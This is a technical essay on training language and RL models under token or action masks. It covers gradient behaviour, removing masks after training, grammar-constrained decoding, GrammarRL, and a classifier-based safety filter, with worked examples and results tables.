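Suppose the first legal token is the correct answer in a set of training texts. Ordinary supervised training lowers the forbidden token's score at every step. Training through the mask doesn't change that score, and it also stops early. Once the first legal token's score has risen by 2 and the second's has fallen by 2, the first has 99% of the masked probability and the gradient is almost zero. Without the mask, this model would still pick the forbidden token 32% of the time.

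Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, splits the ordinary loss into two parts:

$$-\log p(y) = -\log p(S) - \log p_S(y)$$

In the example, the ordinary loss of 1.61 is the sum of 1.20 and 0.41. The first term penalises probability on forbidden tokens, and the second depends on the relative probabilities of the legal ones. Training through the mask keeps only the second term. The first works like a correction penalty, since it is zero when the forbidden tokens have no probability and grows as they gain more. Kim suggests that a trainer could include it at any weight, but compares only weights of 0 and 1, where 1 gives the ordinary loss.

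### Reinforcement learning under a mask

In reinforcement learning, the program samples tokens from the masked distribution and multiplies each token's gradient by its advantage. Differentiating through the mask corresponds to treating the filter as part of the policy, while using the unmasked probabilities corresponds to treating it as part of the environment. The lemma that A2C makes identical updates under both placements doesn't apply here, because the two versions assign different probabilities to the same token.

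The two versions can still have the same expected gradient. Suppose the first legal token earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The average reward under the mask is 2/3, so the advantages are 1/3 and −2/3. The expected gradient through the mask is (0, 2/9, −2/9). When the gradient bypasses the mask, draws of the first legal token contribute −0.156 to the forbidden token's score and draws of the second contribute +0.156. These cancel, leaving the same expected gradient. Whenever the advantages average zero under the mask, the two versions match in this way and neither lowers the forbidden token's score on average.

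The agreement depends on an accurate baseline, the average that the program subtracts from the rewards. If every advantage is too high by $c$, the unmasked version gains an extra expected gradient, as Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) show in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*:

$$c\,(p_S - p)$$

In the example this is $c$ times (−0.7, 0.47, 0.23), so a positive $c$ lowers the forbidden token's score and a negative $c$ raises it. With no baseline, rewards of 1 and 0 for the two allowed tokens give the forbidden score an expected gradient of −0.47, but rewards of 0 and −1 give +0.23. Whether the model learns to avoid the forbidden token then depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The gradient through the mask is (0, 2/9, −2/9) for both pairs of rewards.

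Clipping can also upset the balance. PPO divides each token's new probability by its old one and removes some of the gradient when this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a few updates lower the forbidden token's probability from 0.7 to 0.55 and keep the two legal tokens in the proportion 2 to 1. Both legal probabilities have grown by half, so their unmasked ratio is 1.5. At that ratio, clipping removes the gradient for tokens with positive advantages but keeps it for those with negative ones, which pushes the forbidden token's probability back up. The masked distribution hasn't changed, so the masked ratio is 1 and PPO clips nothing.

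A program can also mix masked and unmasked probabilities by accident. If it divides the unmasked new probability by the masked old one, the ratio in the example starts at 0.3. PPO then learns only from positive advantages, which lowers the forbidden token's probability. Code reviewers should check that both probabilities use the same mask.

These gradients apply to scores, but training changes weights, and the same weights produce every score. An update that raises a legal token's score can therefore change a forbidden token's score, even if that score receives no gradient. If the two tokens have similar meanings, both scores may well rise.

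### Removing the mask after training

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that the gradient through a mask is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy. Depending on the state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

The experiments tested several setups on a small strategy game in which a worker collects resources. Training used PPO for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds. The mask kept the agent from selecting units that don't exist or can't act. Collecting all the resources near the base earns 40 points.

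| Map | Gradient through the mask | Masked sampling, unmasked gradient | Trained through the mask, then mask removed | No mask, best penalty for invalid actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 59.6 | 33.5 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 40 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 38.5 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

The penalty worked only on the smallest map. On the largest, a random choice selects a usable unit about once in 300 tries, so the policy almost never received a reward.

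Training with the unmasked gradient produced returns as high as training with the masked one on most maps, and on the smallest map the worker even learned to fetch resources from the far side. But learning was slower on large maps. On the 24 × 24 map, it took 49% of the training steps to reach 40 points, compared with 18% with the masked gradient. The policy also changed much more between updates, as one would expect if errors in the baseline keep shifting the scores of forbidden actions.

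Removing the mask reduced the return by 16% to 57%. Out of at most 200 steps per episode, the policies chose an invalid unit at 64 on the smallest map and at 150 or more on the two largest. An invalid choice in this game only wastes a turn, and the same policies would have done far worse if it could end the episode.

The number of forbidden options explains much of the damage. Suppose 2 of 576 units are usable and all scores start at zero. With the mask, a policy that raises one usable unit's score to 1.1 and lowers the other's to -1.1 chooses the first 90% of the time. Without the mask, the same policy would choose a usable unit only 0.6% of the time, because the other 574 scores are still zero. The real policies did better, making valid choices at about a quarter of the steps on the largest map. Longer training and shared weights may both have helped.

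### What happens without a mask

Training without a mask shows the policy the consequences of invalid actions, but it can also teach the policy to avoid actions it will need later. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a player who can descend only at a staircase. In every corridor before the staircase, descending is a wasted move, so training lowers its probability. Because all states share the network's weights, the probability also falls in states the player hasn't reached, including the one with the staircase.

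For an action $a$ that is invalid in every visited state, they bound its probability in a new state $s^*$ after $T$ updates:

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau<T} \eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\phi$ the output of the network's last hidden layer. The more the new state resembles the visited ones in that layer, the faster $K_T$ grows. The proof assumes that this layer stays fixed and that the resemblance is positive throughout.

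The bound is exponential in $K_T$, not in the number of updates. Each update adds to $K_T$ an amount proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so suppression slows as that probability falls. An entropy bonus sets a lower limit on the probability, but with a bonus weight of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to prevent suppression in practice.

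Zabounidis and colleagues measured the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which five to eight are typically valid. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames and recovered once the player had visited staircases often enough. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

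The next table gives returns in Craftax for their largest network, after a billion steps of training.

| Training | Return with the exact mask | Return without the exact mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | not needed | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and validity classifier | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Suppression mostly slowed training, since the policy trained without a mask ended only 1.7 points behind the one trained with it. The masked policy failed completely when the mask was removed. Its return was −0.9, and because each lost health point lowers the return by 0.1, that is about what a player would get by achieving nothing and dying.

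The drop is much larger than in Huang and Ontañón's game, perhaps partly because of the test setup. The results table lists the −0.9 under "predicted" masks, although this policy never trained a predictor. If an untrained predictor supplied the mask, it may have blocked valid actions at random, which would be worse than having no mask.

The classifier in the last row shares the policy's hidden layers and learns to predict which actions are valid, with most weight on mistakes that would change the policy's behaviour. In deployment, its predictions replace the exact mask, so the policy still relies on a filter, but one that can be used where nobody can compute the exact rules. Training the classifier also made the hidden layers distinguish states where an action is valid from those where it isn't, which masked training alone does not encourage. The correlation between the two kinds of state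 fell from about 0.8 to 0.4.

### How a grammar constrains a language model

In constrained decoding, a program determines which tokens could still lead to valid output, given the text so far, and masks the rest. If a form requires a number after `"age":`, the mask allows digits and forbids letters. The set of allowed tokens is similar to a safe action set, because it excludes tokens that look fine but make a valid ending impossible.

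A mask that checks only whether a valid ending exists distorts the model's choices. Suppose the grammar allows both A and B as the first token, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. After A, only 1% of what the model would write is valid, and after B, 90% is. Outputs starting with A then make up 0.008 / 0.188, or about 4%, of the model's valid outputs. But the mask leaves A at 80% because both tokens are legal. The model usually picks A, and the mask then forces it through continuations to which it assigns very low probability.

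*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) shows such a trap in a system that turns English sentences into glosses, the capitalised labels linguists use to write down sign language. The model gave the token THE a probability of 0.82. No gloss consisted of THE alone, so the grammar forced the model to complete it as THEREFORE-DESC, which had nothing to do with the sentence.

The more probability a mask removes, the more it distorts the model's distribution. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, prove that masking and rescaling gives the distribution closest to the model's own of all those that avoid the forbidden tokens. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a mask equals $-\log p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. The divergence is 1.20 if that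 probability is 0.3, but only 0.01 if it is 0.99. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), which studies how models decide whether to call a software tool, likewise argues that the harm from masking depends on how much probability the model had put outside the allowed set.

This helps explain why Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found, in *Constrained Decoding*, that most of the harm attributed to masking in eleven open models came from differences in prompts and output formats. When a prompt already leads the model to use the right format, the mask has little to remove.

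### Supervised training through a grammar

A model trained through the mask doesn't have to learn rules that a program will enforce anyway. Kim measured the benefit on artificial programming tasks. In one, a statement lists 12 of 61 variable names, and the model has to predict which of the 12 comes next. Trained through the mask, the model only has to learn how often each listed name occurs, whereas in ordinary training it also has to learn to lower the probability of the other 49.

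Kim proves that if the mask can allow any $m$ names from a large enough pool, the last hidden layer needs at least $m-1$ units with the mask and $2m$ without it. In this task $m = 12$, so the minimums are 11 and 24. In the experiment, the excess loss (the part above the unavoidable minimum) with the mask fell from 0.01 to 0.0004 when the layer grew from 10 to 11 units. With ordinary training, it was still 0.05 at 64 units.

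In another task, the model had to evaluate an arithmetic formula to know which group of names was legal. Models trained through the mask had an excess loss of about 0.00003 whether they had two, four or eight layers, because the mask evaluated the formula for them. With ordinary training, the excess loss was 1.1 with two layers and still 0.53 with eight.

Models trained without the mask may look worse partly because any probability they put on forbidden tokens raises their loss. Kim also scored them with the mask on, and they still did worse. In an experiment on the amount of training data, their masked excess loss was about 0.007 after 36 million examples, compared with 0.0004 after 2.4 million examples of training through the mask.

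Kim trained the models through the mask but didn't test them with it removed, and the method assumes that the mask always runs. The training objective depends only on the relative probabilities of the legal tokens, so it doesn't penalize a model for putting probability on forbidden ones. The results come from small models and invented languages, so the benefit for a large model that has already learned most of a language's grammar is unknown.

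*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) applies the same loss to a practical task, translating English into the kind of formal language Alshiekh and colleagues used for their safety rules. It argues that "no gradient signal is wasted on tokens that can never be correct". It also compares training curves with and without the grammar, but a lower curve with the grammar doesn't by itself mean a better model, because the masked loss is never higher than the ordinary loss for the same model (0.41 versus 1.61 in the example above).

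### GrammarRL

Tuccio and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model to avoid the grammar's traps. For each input, the model generates four candidate outputs under the grammar, three by random sampling and one by beam search, which follows several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable.

A frozen copy of the original model then scores each candidate in two ways, so training needs no correct answers. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the output given the input. The reverse reward measures how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the output. A candidate's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three.

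Tuccio and colleagues use the grammar only to restrict which candidates the model writes. They compute the rewards and the loss from unmasked probabilities, so no gradient passes through the mask. They chose this because rescaling the probabilities of the allowed tokens hides how unlikely those tokens were. If the mask allows only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, rescaling turns these into 2/3 and 1/3, and it gives the same result for 0.002 and 0.001.

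The experiments tested three sizes of Llama model on translation into glosses, sorting scientific abstracts into a hierarchy of subjects, and finding names in news text. The table gives scores out of 100 for the smallest and largest models. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable legal token.

| Task and model size | Original, greedy | Original, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
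| Glosses, 1 billion parameters | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses, 8 billion | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1 billion | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 8 billion | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1 billion | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 8 billion | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat greedy decoding of the original model by an average of 9.8 points across all nine combinations. It also beat beam search on the first two tasks, using about a third of the computation per output. Each version was trained only once, so the figures don't show how much results vary between training runs.

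Training with either reward alone led to outputs that were valid but poor. In the name-finding task, an empty field is always valid. With only the direct reward, the 1-billion-parameter model left 24% of the fields that should have contained a name empty, up from 9% before training. With only the reverse reward, it left 2% empty, but it probably filled some with wrong names, since it scored lower than with the direct reward.

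All of these results were measured with the grammar on, so they don't show whether the models learned to write valid output without it. Little in the objective would teach them to do this. The rewards depend on the finished text, which is always valid, and not on the probability the trained model gives forbidden tokens. The loss also has a term for keeping the model close to the frozen copy, but as printed, this term has the same gradient as lowering every advantage by 0.02, which would slightly raise the probability of forbidden tokens on average. Tuccio and colleagues point out that changing the grammar requires new training.

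### Comparing the two gradients in a language model

GrammarRL was never trained with gradients through the mask, so the two versions can't be compared. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of mask. Many programs for training language models sample only from the most probable tokens, such as the top 20, but compute the gradient as if every token had been possible. Wang and colleagues studied this mismatch in models trained to solve math problems.

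In their runs, long answers failed more often than short ones. Long answers contain more tokens, so the average advantage per token was negative even though the answers' advantages summed to zero. By the formula above, a negative average pushes probability towards the tokens that the sampler excludes.

After 20 updates with the unmasked gradient, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 78.7% of the test problems. Ten more of these updates lowered the score to 75.3%. From the same starting point, ten updates through the mask raised it to 84.2%, about the same as training without a mask at all. Part of that gain may be recovery from damage done by the first 20 updates.

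The unmasked gradient did more harm in longer runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, where the score fell to zero by step 50. Adding a baseline that made the average advantage per token zero only delayed the decline, because the average still varied across parts of the answer. When the gradient was computed through the mask, the model solved 69.2% of problems after 100 steps.

Multiplying each token's gradient by an importance ratio, a standard correction, left 98% of the drift. The ratio is the token's unmasked probability divided by its masked probability. For a mask, it equals $p(S)$ for every legal token, so the correction reduces the drift only by the small share of probability that the mask removes. Using four clipped PPO updates per batch instead of one made the drift seven times as large.

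These masks remove tokens to which the model assigns low probability, whereas a grammar may remove the most probable token. The drift formula holds for both, and the drift is proportional to the probability removed. A sampler that keeps the top 95% of the probability removes at most 5% at each step. Removing the forbidden token, which has probability 0.7, would produce a drift 14 times as large as removing 5%, for the same error in the baseline. GrammarRL's final scores show no collapse, but it used very small learning rates and a penalty for diverging from the original model.

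The remedy is to apply the sampler's mask again when computing the gradient. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the formula, in which the training program also sets the score of every excluded token to minus infinity. Its own experiments avoid the problem by sampling from all tokens. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) trains a model that first picks a conversation strategy from a list and then writes a reply. During training, the old and new probabilities of the strategy are both computed over the allowed list, while those of the reply are computed over the full vocabulary.

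### Testing a language model without its grammar

A full comparison would train one model through the grammar and another without it, then test both with the grammar on and off. None of these language-model studies does all of that. Kim comes closest, but doesn't turn the grammar off to test the model trained through it.

A filter-off test is easier for a language model than for a robot, because logs recorded with the grammar on already contain part of the answer. Let $S_t$ be the set of legal tokens at step $t$. The masked model writes a valid text with the unmasked model's probability divided by the product of all the $p(S_t)$. Averaging that product over texts sampled under the mask therefore gives the share of outputs that would be valid without it:

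$$P(\text{valid without the mask}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{masked}}\Big[\prod_t p(S_t)\Big]$$

If the legal tokens have a total probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, 37% of the outputs would be valid without the grammar, compared with 90% at 0.999. The formula requires random sampling at the same settings in both cases and texts that reach a valid end. The estimate can be noisy if a few texts dominate the average. It also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so measuring success still requires a real run without the grammar.

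### Where the comparison with projection breaks down

Projection relies on a distance between actions, which tokens don't have. At each step, the mask gives the allowed distribution closest to the model's own, but the token sampled from it may mean something quite different from the forbidden one. In an example from Tuccio and colleagues, the model would have written "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both. It writes "real" instead and ends up with "real disaster", although the grammar also allowed "major success".

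A projection can leave the policy stuck at a poor action, but a mask preserves the legal tokens' gradients, so the model can keep improving its choice among them however much probability it assigns to the forbidden tokens. The gradient vanishes only when a single token is legal, in which case the model has no choice to improve.

The biggest difference is in what the filter guarantees, because a control barrier function describes a physical danger and a grammar describes the form of a text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* that grammatically correct code can still refer to things that don't exist. In one of their tests, all 90 database queries were grammatically correct but named a column that wasn't in the database. They fixed this by filling the grammar with the names that exist at that moment. But even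 a command that deletes every patient record in a hospital database can be grammatical and use only real names.

A mask can also target harmful content directly. Einbinder and colleagues train a classifier to estimate, for each possible next token, the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and forbid tokens whose estimate falls below a threshold. If the estimates are exact, the filter never makes answers less safe on average, and they prove a limit on how many safe answers it disturbs. If the model answers a prompt safely 95% of the time, for example, a threshold of 0.1 disturbs at most 0.6% of the safe answers. But the same threshold guarantees only a 10% chance of a safe ending from any point in the text. Even these guarantees can fail with a learned classifier, so they set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers, which restores the limit on how many safe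 answers are disturbed but not the guarantee of safety.
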